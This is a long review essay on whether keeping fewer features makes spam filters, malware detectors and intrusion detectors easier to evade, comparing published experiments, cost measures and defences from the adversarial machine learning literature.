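# Feature Selection and Classifier Robustness: Does Keeping Fewer Features Make a Model More Fragile?

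## What the claim says and how robustness is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate email, or malicious and harmless files. It uses features, which are input variables such as the presence of a particular word in an email. Feature selection means choosing a subset of the available features and training the classifier only on those. Practitioners do this very often, but researchers disagree about whether it makes a classifier more fragile, meaning easier to fool or more likely to fail when conditions change.

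Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, give the usual aims of selecting features: better predictions, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process behind the data. None of these aims concerns attackers. Removing features can improve predictions by reducing overfitting. With many features and few examples, a classifier picks up patterns that hold only in the training data, by chance. Guyon and Elisseeff's example is gene expression data, where each patient comes with 6,000 to 60,000 variables and a study usually has fewer than 100 patients. Using fewer features can also save money, since a feature may be a paid laboratory test, and it helps understanding because a person can read through a list of ten features but not ten thousand.

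Removing features often lowers ordinary accuracy only slightly. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, cut a spam filter's vocabulary from more than 20,000 words to 500 without a significant loss of accuracy.

Suppose a toy spam filter checks five words. "Free", "winner" and "cheap" each add a point to an email's score, "meeting" and "regards" each subtract a point, and the filter blocks anything that scores above one half. A spam message with all three suspicious words and neither innocent one scores 3, so the spammer needs three changes (deleting suspicious words or adding innocent ones) to get it through. Now suppose "free" and "winner" alone sort the training mail just as well as all five words, and the designer drops the rest. The same message scores 2, so two changes are enough. The smaller filter is just as accurate on ordinary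 mail but takes fewer changes to evade. However, Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, would measure effort relative to the number of features. By that measure the smaller filter is harder to evade, because the spammer must change two features out of two instead of three out of five.

### The strong form and the weak form

The strong form of the claim is that keeping fewer features always makes a model more fragile, which a single counterexample would refute. The weak form is that selecting features only for ordinary accuracy can reduce robustness. One good demonstration is enough to establish the weak form, so the questions worth asking are how often robustness drops and by how much.

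Most researchers who warn about feature selection defend something close to the weak form. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik reported early experiments on spam filters and wrote that feature selection "can open the door for the adversary". According to Zhang and colleagues, this can happen because ordinary selection methods maximise accuracy, or some stand-in for it, on the assumption that future data will resemble the training data, and an attacker deliberately breaks that assumption. They also found that two classifiers with the same number of features can differ a good deal in how hard they are to evade, depending on which features the designer kept, so feature count alone doesn't determine robustness.

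The strong form of the claim has a counterexample. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested network intrusion detectors and found that attacks generally succeeded less often against models with fewer features, though in some settings models with 12 features did worse than models with 30.

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) also offers some indirect support for the weak form. It compares different types of intrusion detector and reports that those with higher ordinary accuracy tend to be less resistant to attack. Because it compares model types, not feature sets, it bears on feature selection only by analogy. Still, if accuracy is a poor guide to robustness when choosing a model, it would be a little surprising if it were a good guide when choosing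 the model's inputs.

### How people choose features

Filter methods, which are unrelated to spam filters, score every feature before training and keep the highest-scoring ones. Li and Vorobeychik, for instance, scored each word by the difference between its frequency in spam and in legitimate mail. This takes little computation, only one score per feature and a sort. But scoring each feature on its own can miss useful combinations. Guyon and Elisseeff construct a case in which two variables are useless individually but separate the classes well together.

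Wrapper methods train the classifier on candidate subsets and compare the results on held-out data. Five words give 31 possible subsets, but 500 words give more than anyone could try, so practitioners search greedily. Forward selection starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that helps most. Backward elimination starts with all of them and repeatedly drops the one whose removal hurts least.

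Embedded methods select features during training itself. The standard example is the lasso, which Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed for linear models. In the form that matters here, training solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,\ w\cdot x_i+b\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|$$

where $x_i$ holds the $d$ feature values of the $i$-th of $n$ training examples, $y_i$ is its label, $w_j$ is the weight on feature $j$, $b$ is a constant, and $\ell$ measures how wrong the prediction is. The second term is the L1 penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. A feature keeps a nonzero weight only if that weight reduces the error by more than $\lambda$ per unit, however small the weight is. Features that fail this test get a weight of exactly zero, which is the same as dropping them. Ridge regression replaces $|w_j|$ with $\tfrac{1}{2}w_j^2$.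 That penalty fades away near zero, so weights become small without vanishing. The elastic net mixes the two penalties.

Bao and colleagues point out that the lasso and ridge regression also treat near-duplicate features differently. Ridge regression spreads weight across a group of correlated features, while the lasso tends to keep one and discard the others. On ordinary data this favours the lasso, since a duplicate adds almost nothing. But when a spammer is trying to evade the filter, keeping the duplicate may mean the spammer has to change one more word.

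People sometimes confuse feature selection with two other ways of making a model smaller. Pruning a neural network removes individual weights. It removes an input only if it cuts every connection leading out of that input, so a heavily pruned network may still use every feature. (In a linear classifier, which has one weight per feature, removing a weight also removes the feature.) Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original features with a smaller number of new ones, each a weighted sum of the old. A spam filter built on ten principal components still depends on the whole vocabulary, so a spammer can still affect its output through any word. Evidence that PCA helps or hurts robustness is therefore not evidence about feature selection.

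Before selecting features, a designer also decides what counts as a feature. If the designer leaves out the misspelling "prof1t", a spammer can use it freely against both the full and reduced models. Bao and colleagues call this decision feature representation and keep it separate from selection.

### Four things called robustness

A good deal of the disagreement comes from the word "robustness", which covers at least four properties.

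Resistance to evasion concerns attacks at test time, when an attacker alters an input so that the already trained classifier mislabels it, as the spammer does by deleting "winner". Resistance to poisoning concerns attacks on the training data, where an attacker plants examples to worsen the learned classifier or its choice of features. The OECD's summary of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency, lists evasion and poisoning as separate kinds of attack.

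The other two properties don't involve an attacker. The first is accuracy under distribution shift, which is how well the classifier does on data that differ from its training data. A well-known test case is Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds mostly appear against one kind of background and land birds against another. The background is a spurious feature, and a classifier that learns it instead of the bird does well until birds appear against the other background. The second is accuracy when features are missing, because a sensor failed or a clinic skipped a test. Feature selection can help here, because the classifier is unaffected when a feature it doesn't use is missing, but it can also hurt, because a classifier with few features has less to fall back on when it loses one.

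A result about one of these properties doesn't carry over to the others. The lasso, for example, has a reputation for robustness. But in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) poisoned the training data of a malware detector, and the lasso held up slightly worse than ridge regression. Their explanation is that the L1 penalty protects against random noise by accepting some systematic error (bias) in exchange for a model that varies less from one training sample to the next, whereas poisoning adds systematic error, which the penalty doesn't reduce.

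Robustness to evasion and robustness to distribution shift can also change in opposite directions, so an improvement in one kind of robustness doesn't tell you whether another has improved or worsened. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies how accuracy under shift changes when a classifier is trained on deliberately perturbed inputs, a standard defence against evasion. In many cases the defence increased reliance on the spurious feature and reduced accuracy under shift. In others, such as when the spurious link was only moderately strong and the change to each feature was capped, it improved accuracy under shift. These results come from theory for linear classifiers and experiments on synthetic data, and they don't address feature selection.

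### Putting a number on evasion

For evasion, the most common yardstick is the smallest change that works. Let $x$ be the feature values of a malicious input and $g$ the classifier's score, with $g(x)\ge 0$ meaning "malicious" and $g(x)<0$ meaning "legitimate". The attacker's best move is

$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x'}\ c(x',x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x')<0$$

where $c$ measures the distance between the altered input and the original. The minimum evasion cost of $x$ is $c(x^{*},x)$. Averaging it over malicious inputs gives what researchers call the hardness of evasion:

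$$S=\mathbb{E}_{x\,\sim\,\text{malicious}}\big[\,c(x^{*},x)\,\big]$$

In the toy spam example, the message with three suspicious words has a minimum evasion cost of 3 against the five-word filter and 2 against the two-word filter.

Because hardness of evasion is an average, a filter with a fairly high score may still let some messages through after a single edit. For classifiers more complicated than linear ones, researchers usually have to search for $x^{*}$ step by step, and the search may stop at a change that works but isn't the smallest one. The measured hardness of evasion is then too high, which makes the classifier look safer than it is.

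Measured robustness also depends on $c$, the function that measures the size of an alteration. If two different alterations would both get an input past the classifier, the choice of $c$ can determine which one counts as smaller. L1 adds up the absolute changes to the features, L2 takes the Euclidean length of the change, and L-infinity takes the largest change to any single feature.

| Changes to the three features | L1 cost | L2 cost | L-infinity cost |
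|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3, 0, −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| +0.25, +0.25, −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The alteration in the top row has the lower L1 cost, while the one in the bottom row has the lower L2 and L-infinity costs. Zhang and colleagues suggest the L1 cost when an attacker finds it easier to change a few features a lot, and the L2 cost when it is easier to change many features slightly. For features that only record whether a word is present, the L1 cost is the number of words changed, so it suits spam. The L-infinity cost describes an attacker who can change every feature at once, as long as no single feature changes much. It is the natural measure for some standard attacks on neural networks but fits spam poorly, because a word is either present or absent.

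None of the three reflects that some changes matter more to the attacker than others. Li and Vorobeychik therefore start from a weighted L1 cost, $\sum_i a_i|x'_i-x_i|$, where $a_i$ is how much the attacker cares about feature $i$. A spammer selling watches, for example, cares less about losing the word "regards" than "watches". Some changes may also be ruled out. Zhang and colleagues note that adding an object to a PDF file is easy, while removing one tends to corrupt the file, so in their malware tests the attacker could only add objects.

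Other experiments limit how much an attacker can change each input and count how many attacks succeed. elShehaby and Matrawy report the attack success rate, the share of altered inputs that flip a correct prediction to an incorrect one. Zhang and colleagues, who also measure hardness of evasion, allow up to 20 changed words per email and measure how much spam the filter still catches while wrongly blocking 1% of legitimate mail. Fixing that rate at 1% is important because a filter could otherwise look robust just by blocking more mail.

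### What the attacker knows

The formula for $x^{*}$ assumes that the attacker can compute $g$. Researchers call this perfect knowledge, meaning that the attacker has the trained classifier or everything needed to rebuild it. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption gives a worst case.

An attacker with limited knowledge has to work with a substitute. They collect similar data, train their own classifier $\hat g$ on it, craft inputs that fool $\hat g$, and send those to the real system. Stopping just past the substitute's boundary would be a mistake, since the real boundary lies somewhere slightly different. So Zhang and colleagues have this attacker push as deep into legitimate territory as the budget allows:

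$$\min_{x'}\ \hat g(x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x',x)\le c_{\max}$$

The substitute doesn't need to be very good. In their spam experiment, it learned from 500 emails while the real filter learned from 2,500, yet attackers who changed up to 20 words could still get a message past the real filter almost every time. Xiao and colleagues also found that poisoning attacks based on substitute data did about as much damage as those based on the real training set.

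Even the "limited" attacker knew which features were available to the system in both sets of experiments. Zhang and colleagues also note that their spam result assumes the attacker knows which words the filter selected. A spammer who had to guess would presumably waste some of the 20 changes on words that the filter ignores. elShehaby and Matrawy give their attacker full access to the model, and they acknowledge that this is unrealistic for intrusion detectors, which outsiders can't normally inspect or query.

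## Spam filters that look at fewer words

A mail provider that gives every user a personal spam filter must keep them all in fast memory, which gets expensive if each holds a million weights. In *Going Mini*, Sculley and Cormack (2009) trained filters on between 2 and 64 features, when about a million was typical. The features were four-character strings, not words. On one standard collection of emails, the best 64-feature filters did about as well as the median entrant in a 2007 competition with 36 entries. When non-experts labelled the training mail and got some of it wrong, several of the tiny filters beat, on two of three collections, a linear support vector machine (SVM) that had every feature available. An SVM is a classifier that puts the boundary between two classes as far as it can from the nearest training examples.

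Sculley and Cormack did not test their filters against a spammer who adapts. Li and Vorobeychik tested filters with small vocabularies this way in 2014, and their paper is the clearest early case against aggressive feature selection.

### Fewer words to change, more words to hide behind

A small filter vocabulary helps the spammer in two ways. The spammer has fewer words to change, and more of the possible substitutes for those words are outside that vocabulary.

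In a linear filter, changing word $i$ lowers a message's score by at most $|w_i|$, the size of that word's weight. The spammer therefore starts with the heaviest words and works down until the score drops below zero. Suppose a message's suspicious words add up to 4 and the filter subtracts a constant 1.5, giving a score of 2.5. To get through, the spammer has to delete both words if there are two with a weight of 2 each, but six words if there are eight with a weight of 0.5 each.

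Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed spreading weight as evenly as possible for this reason. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, tried to do this by averaging several linear filters, each trained on a different random sample of the emails. The averaged filters had more even weights and were harder to evade in every configuration tested. Averaging filters trained on random subsets of the words was less reliable and never helped the SVM. All of these filters drew on the same 20,000 words, so the results bear directly on how a filter distributes its weight and only indirectly on how many features it keeps.

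The same three researchers later varied the vocabulary size. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) trained two linear classifiers, an SVM and logistic regression, on 10,000 emails with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words. With no attacker, the eight filters performed about equally well. The researchers then let a spammer with perfect knowledge of the filter change more and more words in each email. Logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly did best at every level of effort, but even so, changing 30 to 50 words, depending on the filter, was enough to get every spam message through. The result for this one filter doesn't show that each increase in vocabulary helped.

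Spammers can also evade a filter by substituting words. Suppose the designer keeps "money" and drops "cash", because "money" alone is enough to sort the training mail. The spammer can then write "cash" instead, which keeps the message's meaning but no longer triggers the filter. Li and Vorobeychik call this feature cross-substitution. In the published reviews of their NeurIPS paper, an anonymous reviewer gave a reason to expect the problem to grow as the vocabulary shrinks, because the more words a designer drops, the more likely it is that one of them is equivalent to a word the filter still uses. The reviewer also worried that the idea might apply only to text, and Li and Vorobeychik replied with an example from intrusion detection. On a Unix system, a script can copy a file with the command "cp" or with "cat", so a detector that has learned only one of them is easy to evade.

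Spammers can also find substitutes without the designer's help. Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues automated this in 2007 in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*. Their program found the suspicious words in a message, looked up synonyms in a lexical database and inserted the least suspicious one. If a very suspicious word had no better synonym, the program swapped a letter for a lookalike, such as "@" for "a". Out of 100 spam emails, the number that the filter DSPAM missed rose from 25 to 56, while SpamAssassin went from 25 to 32 and Gmail from 15 to 23. SpamAssassin held up better partly because it also checks for features such as blacklisted links, which rewording doesn't change. Nobody had cut these filters' vocabularies for the experiment. The substitutes worked because the filters scored them as less suspicious, and dropping a word from the vocabulary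 goes further, since the word then has no effect on the score.

### What a swap costs the spammer

Li and Vorobeychik argue that this problem is hidden by the usual measure of effort, the weighted L1 cost $\sum_i a_i|x'_i-x_i|$, which they call distance-based.

Suppose a spammer changes "Clearance sale, save money" to "Claerance sale, save cash", every $a_i$ is 1, and all the words involved are features. Replacing "money" with "cash" adds 2 to the measure, because one word goes from present to absent and the other from absent to present. The misspelling adds another 2 for the same reason. Deleting "money" would add only 1, so by this measure a spammer should prefer cutting the selling point to rewording it, which is the wrong preference for anyone with something to sell.

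Their alternative gives each feature $i$ an equivalence class $F_i$, the set of features that can stand in for it, such as synonyms or words a couple of letters away. The equivalence-based cost is

$$c(x',x)=\sum_i\ \min_{j\in F_i:\ x_j\oplus x'_j=1}\ a_i\,|x'_j-x_i|$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that exactly one of the two values is 1, so $j$ runs over the members of the class that the spammer added or removed. An unchanged class adds nothing to the cost. For "money", the original value is 1. The new value of "cash", a changed member of the same class, is also 1, so the difference is zero and so is the minimum. For "cash", the original value is 0 and the new value of "money" is 0, so that term is also zero.

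| Change to the message | Distance-based cost | Equivalence-based cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "money" | 1 | 1 |
| Replace "money" with "cash" | 2 | 0 |
| Replace "clearance" with "claerance" | 2 | 0 |
| Make both replacements | 4 | 0 |

On a collection of Enron emails, evading the filter took much less effort under the equivalence-based cost, and the gap widened as the equivalence classes grew.

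A cost of zero for substitutions is too low, however. A second NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that enough substitutions will ruin a message, until even a gullible reader ignores it. The authors answered that the choice of equivalence classes should prevent this, and that they also cap the spammer's total cost. But the cap doesn't limit substitutions that cost nothing, so in this model a spammer could misspell every word in the email and stay under the cap.

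### Testing filters of different sizes

In the experiments, each spam message in the test data represents a spammer who would prefer to send exactly that message. The spammer looks for the version that gets through the filter with the least change. If even that version requires more change than a set limit allows, the spammer sends the original.

The search in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) starts from a legitimate email, which the filter passes, and restores the features of the ideal spam message one at a time, undoing any step that gets the message blocked. It also tries restoring two features at once in exchange for altering a new one, and ends when neither kind of step helps. With a linear classifier and the distance-based cost, the original version of this algorithm always finds a message whose cost is at most twice the minimum. It has no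 such guarantee with other classifiers, so a better attacker might do more damage than the experiments suggest.

The model also includes a query budget, which limits how many test messages the spammer can send to see what gets blocked. In the experiments on feature count, queries were unlimited and only the cost budget varied.

| Data | Training and test examples per fold | Balance | Features available | Feature counts tried |
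|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 3,172 and 2,000 | Equal spam and legitimate mail | 3,000 | 5 to 1,000 |
| Ling-spam email | 1,158 and 289 | Five times as much legitimate mail as spam | 1,000 | 5 to 500 |
| UCI internet advertisements | 476 and 119 | Four times as many advertisements as other items | 200 | 5 to 200 |

Li and Vorobeychik ranked the features once, by difference in frequency. For each feature count $n$, they trained four kinds of classifier on the same top $n$ features: naive Bayes, a linear SVM, an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, and a neural network. Naive Bayes treats words as if they occurred independently, and an RBF kernel lets an SVM draw curved boundaries.

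Error was typically lowest at a moderate number of features when there was no attacker, and the best number tended to be higher when there was one, whichever cost function the attacker used. Textbooks discuss two sources of error, models too simple to fit the pattern and models that overfit their training data, and the paper describes evasion as a third. Using few features protects against overfitting but exposes the filter to evasion, so the best number of features rises once someone is attacking. When much of the traffic was malicious, evasion could account for most of the test error.

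Substitution raised the error further. With classes built from changes of one or two letters, the increase was fairly small and clearest at a cost budget of 5. Spammers with much smaller budgets couldn't do much even with substitutes, while those with much larger budgets could evade the filter without them. In the 2018 paper's Enron results, the error rises as the classes grow to allow up to two, three and four changed letters.

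### Did the best feature count really move?

One NeurIPS reviewer looked at the plots and mostly couldn't see the upward shift. An unbiased reader, the reviewer wrote, might conclude that "there is no shift in the majority of cases", in which case it was unclear whether the third source of error existed at all. (The reviewer still called it a nice paper with an interesting core idea.)

The researchers replied that ordinary error is often flat over a wide range of feature counts, in which case they follow a common rule and take the smallest count that reaches the minimum. By that rule, they said, most of the plots do show a shift. They added that they "do not claim universality" and pointed to a case in which evasion did not change the best count.

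This reply narrows the finding considerably. Suppose 100, 200 and 400 words all give the same error on ordinary mail. A designer who follows the usual rule, which is to keep the smallest vocabulary that works, chooses 100. If a spammer does less damage at 400, the best count for that designer moves from 100 to 400, but a designer who had already kept 400 words has nothing to change. The experiment is therefore best read as evidence against the usual rule. That is still useful to know, because wherever the error curve is flat, a designer can keep more words without losing accuracy on ordinary mail.

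It's hard to say how large the shift is because the paper reports most of its results as curves and doesn't list the best counts. The test set has only 119 examples, so a single extra mistake raises the error by 0.8 percentage points. The features only record whether something is present, so the results may not carry over to classifiers that use continuous measurements.

The experiment also used only one ranking rule, which scores each word on its own. Two synonyms that are about equally common in spam therefore get similar scores and are often kept or dropped together. The lasso is more likely to keep one and drop the other, which would help a spammer who replaces words with synonyms the filter ignores. The experiment may therefore understate the danger of some selection methods, and it doesn't cover methods that choose features against a simulated attacker. It also measures the spammer's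 total effort, which Bao and colleagues consider the wrong measure for comparing filters of different sizes.

### Two repairs

Li and Vorobeychik propose two defences. The simpler one is to train on equivalence classes instead of individual words. "Money" and "cash" become one feature, which is present if either word is, and "clearance" and "claerance" become another. (If the features are word counts, the designer adds the counts together.) Swapping one word for another in the same class then doesn't change the filter's input. The classifier has fewer features but can be harder to evade, because the designer merged words instead of discarding them.

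On the Enron data this often did much better than two earlier defences based on game theory. On Ling-spam it did relatively poorly, although an ordinary SVM already had a fairly low error there. The paper says only that the method's performance depends on the data. Merging probably throws away real distinctions, such as the one between "cash" and "case", which differ by one letter. Ling-spam's legitimate messages come from a linguistics mailing list, where "case" is a technical term, so this kind of confusion may partly explain the result.

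The other defence builds the spammer's reaction into training. It treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the others respond after seeing the move. Here the designer commits to a linear filter with weights $w$, and each spammer then picks the best reply. Training solves

$$\min_{w}\ \alpha\!\!\sum_{j\ \text{legitimate}}\!\!\ell(-w\cdot x_j)\;+\;(1-\alpha)\!\!\sum_{j\ \text{malicious}}\!\!\ell\big(w\cdot F(x_j;w)\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$$

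where $F(x_j;w)$ is the message that spammer $j$ sends after seeing the filter, $\ell(m)=\max(0,1-m)$ penalises scores on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and $\alpha$ sets how much blocked legitimate mail matters compared with missed spam. The last term is the lasso's penalty, so the filter faces pressure to use few features and pressure to withstand evasion at the same time, and the solution settles how many it uses.

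The difficulty is that $F$ depends on $w$, so every change to the weights changes the spam. The paper rewrites the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Variables that can only be 0 or 1 record which attack each spammer chooses, and constraints force that choice to be the lowest-cost attack that gets through. Written out in full, the program needs constraints for every possible message, and thirty words already allow about a billion combinations.

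Two shortcuts make finding the best filter manageable. One is to group the spam into 100 clusters and represent each with a single spammer. The other is to start with only a few possible attacks and solve for the best filter against them. The next step is to work out how the spammers would respond to that filter, add those responses to the list and solve again, repeating until no new attacks turn up.

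The resulting filter had clearly lower error under attack than an ordinary SVM and the two earlier game-theoretic defences on all three datasets. It also used more features when the spammers had a larger query budget, even though the penalty always favoured a small vocabulary. In some ways this is better evidence for the upward shift than the disputed curves, because nobody had to pick a ranking rule or break a tie. But these filters are linear, and they were trained against the same kind of spammer that later attacked them.

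In their 2018 paper, Li and Vorobeychik say that the game-based method only scales to dozens of features, which is a problem for a defence that calls for more of them. The paper offers an approach that needs less computation, handles thousands of features and works with any classifier. The designer trains a filter, generates messages that evade it, adds them to the training data labelled as spam, and retrains until no new evasions appear, which usually took 5 to 20 rounds. The resulting filters did nearly as well as those from the exact method, and they held up reasonably well when spammers behaved somewhat differently from the ones simulated in training.

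### How people get past a filter

The spammers described so far are all algorithms, but Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) recruited 265 people online to play the role in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*. Each participant saw a spam or phishing email and had 20 attempts to edit it to get it past a hidden naive Bayes filter with a 500-word vocabulary. Participants earned between $1 and $5, depending on how close their best successful version stayed to the original.

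The participants used substitutions when these carried no penalty. The researchers randomly assigned one of two scoring rules, and average scores were 25% higher under the rule that didn't penalise swaps. In another condition, where the filter made random errors 10% of the time, the advantage was only 3%, which could easily be chance. Changes of one or two characters made up more than 45% of all edits, while synonyms made up less than 3%. Some of the small changes were probably accidental, since many short words are only a letter or two apart. Still, misspellings such as "claerance" seem to be a more realistic threat than synonyms such as "cash", at least from people working by hand.

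The experiment also offers some evidence on vocabulary size. Participants had more trouble getting an email past the filter when the filter's vocabulary covered more of the email's words. In the condition with random errors, the fitted model implies that covering an extra 10% of an email's words roughly doubles the odds that the filter blocks an attempt. Ke and colleagues take this as a sign that aggressive feature reduction can make evasion easier. But they used the same 500 words throughout, so coverage varied only because the ten emails contained different words. An email with more words from the filter's vocabulary may also just be more blatant spam. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test participants with the same emails and filters trained on vocabularies of different sizes.

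## The reply that counts the attacker's effort per feature

In their 2018 paper, Bao and colleagues say they "empirically disprove" the idea that feature selection makes a classifier easier to evade. They are responding to Zhang and colleagues and to the vocabulary experiment by Biggio, Fumera and Roli. They don't mention Li and Vorobeychik.

They object to how the earlier researchers selected features, arguing that filter and wrapper methods often produce worse models than embedded methods such as the lasso. But their main objection is that the earlier papers compared the total change needed to evade classifiers with different numbers of features, which they consider unfair to classifiers with fewer.

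### Effort as a share of the input

Suppose every feature takes a value between 0 and 1, and the attacker's changes have to add up to 2. Against a classifier with 100 features, that is 2% of the largest change anyone could make. Against a classifier with 10 features, it is 20%. Bao and colleagues therefore divide the minimum evasion cost by a factor that depends on the number of features:

$$\text{normalised cost}=\frac{c_p}{f^{1/p}}$$

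Here $c_p$ is the minimum evasion cost under the L1, L2 or L-infinity measure ($p$ is 1, 2 or infinity), and $f$ is the number of features. Dividing each cost by the largest possible distance between two inputs expresses it as a share of that maximum. The largest distance is $f$ for L1, $\sqrt{f}$ for L2 and 1 for L-infinity, so the L-infinity cost is unchanged.

The divisor comes from *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018), which uses it to compare attacks on images of different sizes. If an attacker changes every pixel by about the same amount, the L1 size of the change grows in proportion to the number of pixels, and the L2 size grows with its square root. Scaling the limit on the attacker's change in the same way keeps the ratio of image to noise constant, and the paper uses that ratio as a rough measure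 of what the human eye notices. Its reasoning is about resized or cropped natural images.

### A useless feature tilts the boundary

Bao and colleagues also give a reason to expect smaller models to be safer. They generate ten points in each of two classes, and each point has two features. The first feature averages 2 in one class and 4 in the other, so the best boundary is a vertical line at 3. The second feature averages 3 in both classes and carries no information.

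An SVM that uses both features draws a tilted line because, with so few points, the second feature differs slightly between the classes by chance. The classifier mislabels points in the wedge between this line and the correct vertical one, and an attacker can aim for that wedge. An SVM that uses only the first feature puts its boundary much closer to the correct line.

This is a good argument for dropping useless features, especially when data are scarce. It gives little support for dropping useful ones, which heavy selection ends up doing. If this effect were the main one, smaller models would take more effort to evade even before dividing by the number of features, so the undivided effort is a fair test of it.

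### Two readings of the same images

The experiments use logistic regression with a lasso penalty on three datasets. The first contains 14,251 images of sevens and nines from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the 784 pixels of each image as features. The second, on ransomware, describes 1,770 programs by how often they make each of 232 system calls. The third, on malware, describes 11,944 PDF files by 114 keywords.

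In each of ten rounds, the researchers trained the classifier on nine tenths of the data and attacked it on the rest. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier. The attack changed the input in repeated steps to increase the classifier's error while keeping the change within a limit, and a binary search found the smallest limit at which the attack succeeded.

The researchers varied the number of features by changing the strength of the penalty. The software left tiny weights where the lasso should produce zeros, so they also zeroed every weight below a threshold. Because penalty strength and feature count changed together, the experiment can't fully separate their effects. That could matter because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that strong regularisation, though of a different kind, weakens the link between input size and vulnerability in neural networks. Retraining on the same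 ten pixels with a light penalty would have helped separate the two effects.

For MNIST, the paper gives the costs both before and after dividing:

| Attack | Raw cost | How much dividing favours 10 features over 784 | Reported rise in normalised cost, from 784 features to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | About three times as high with 784 features | 78.4 times | 4 times |
| L2 | Somewhat higher with 784 features | 8.9 times | 7 times |
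| L-infinity | Higher with 10 features | None | 10 times |

The raw L1 result agrees with the papers that Bao and colleagues set out to refute. It comes from the lasso, so the earlier researchers' selection methods can't be the main reason for the disagreement. On L1 attacks, the two sides mostly disagree about whether to divide the attacker's effort by the number of features.

The L-infinity result is much better evidence for their side, because it doesn't depend on dividing the attacker's effort by the number of features. An attacker who can change every pixel the classifier reads has to change each one about ten times as much when the classifier reads only ten pixels. L1 and L-infinity attacks give opposite answers because of how a linear classifier spreads its weight across features.

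### Figures that don't fit together

The two L1 figures for MNIST can't both be right. If the full model takes three times as much effort to evade, dividing by the number of features (784 for the full model, 10 for the small one) gives the small model a 26-fold advantage (78.4 divided by 3), not a fourfold one. A fourfold advantage would require the full model to take about 20 times as much raw effort to evade as the small one. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which figure is wrong, but the small model is harder to evade per feature in either case. The L2 figures are consistent, since a sevenfold rise means that the raw effort for the small model was about 79% of that for the full model.

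The text on L-infinity attacks also contradicts itself, but here the intended meaning is fairly clear. According to one sentence, the attacker's effort "decreases" as features are removed, yet the paper presents this as the opposite of the L1 pattern, in which effort also fell. Dividing by the number of features changes nothing for L-infinity, so the tenfold rise must already be present in the raw effort, and "decreases" should almost certainly read "increases".

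Bao and colleagues average the three normalised costs into a security score, which they say is about five times as high with 10 features as with 784. That doesn't fit the four-, seven- and tenfold rises in the individual costs. For any input, the normalised L-infinity cost is at least as large as the L2 cost, which is at least as large as the L1 cost. The cost that rose most therefore has the most weight in the average, and the score should have risen at least sevenfold. Replacing the fourfold rise with a 26-fold one doesn't resolve the mismatch. The printed formula for the score also divides by $f^{1/p}$ a second time, but following it literally would make the rise larger.

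The accuracy figures raise no such problems:

| Data | Features kept | Security score compared with the full model | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 of 784 | About 2 times | About 1.5 points |
| MNIST | 10 of 784 | About 5 times | About 4.5 points |
| Ransomware | 50 of 232 | About 2 times | Very little |
| Ransomware | 10 of 232 | About 3.5 times | About 6 points |
| PDF malware | 10 of 114 | About 1.7 times | 0.3 points |

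On MNIST, cutting to ten features lowers accuracy by 4.5 points, or roughly 640 extra mistakes over the whole set of images, even without an attack. On the PDF files, the same cut adds only about 36 mistakes. That is a small loss to accept if the security score measures something an attacker cares about.

### What an attacker pays for

The effort per feature mostly doesn't matter to a spammer, whose work depends on the total number of changes. Suppose evading a 1,000-word filter takes 30 changes and evading a 10-word filter takes two. Those changes are 3% and 20% of the features, so by this measure the small filter is almost seven times as robust. But the spammer has to edit only two words to evade it, instead of 30.

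A filter that looks only for the word "free" shows the problem even more clearly. A spammer can evade it by deleting one word, so it is about as easy to evade as a filter can be. But that word is 100% of the filter's features, so the filter gets the highest possible normalised cost.

Dividing by the feature count is hard to justify even for images, where the idea started. Someone looking at an altered image of a seven sees all 784 pixels, including the 774 that the small classifier ignores. If the aim is to measure how noticeable the change is, the divisor should be the same for both classifiers, which gives the same result as comparing the attacker's total effort. The scaling that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use makes sense when the image itself has fewer pixels, but feature selection doesn't change the image.

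Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that for data such as transaction records, researchers should judge an alteration by what it costs the attacker rather than by how similar the altered input looks. One of their examples is a fraud detector that checks the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone costs the fraudster something, and that cost doesn't depend on how many other features the detector checks. In their framework, costs can add up across features, and the attacker's expected loss from getting caught can be subtracted from the gain.

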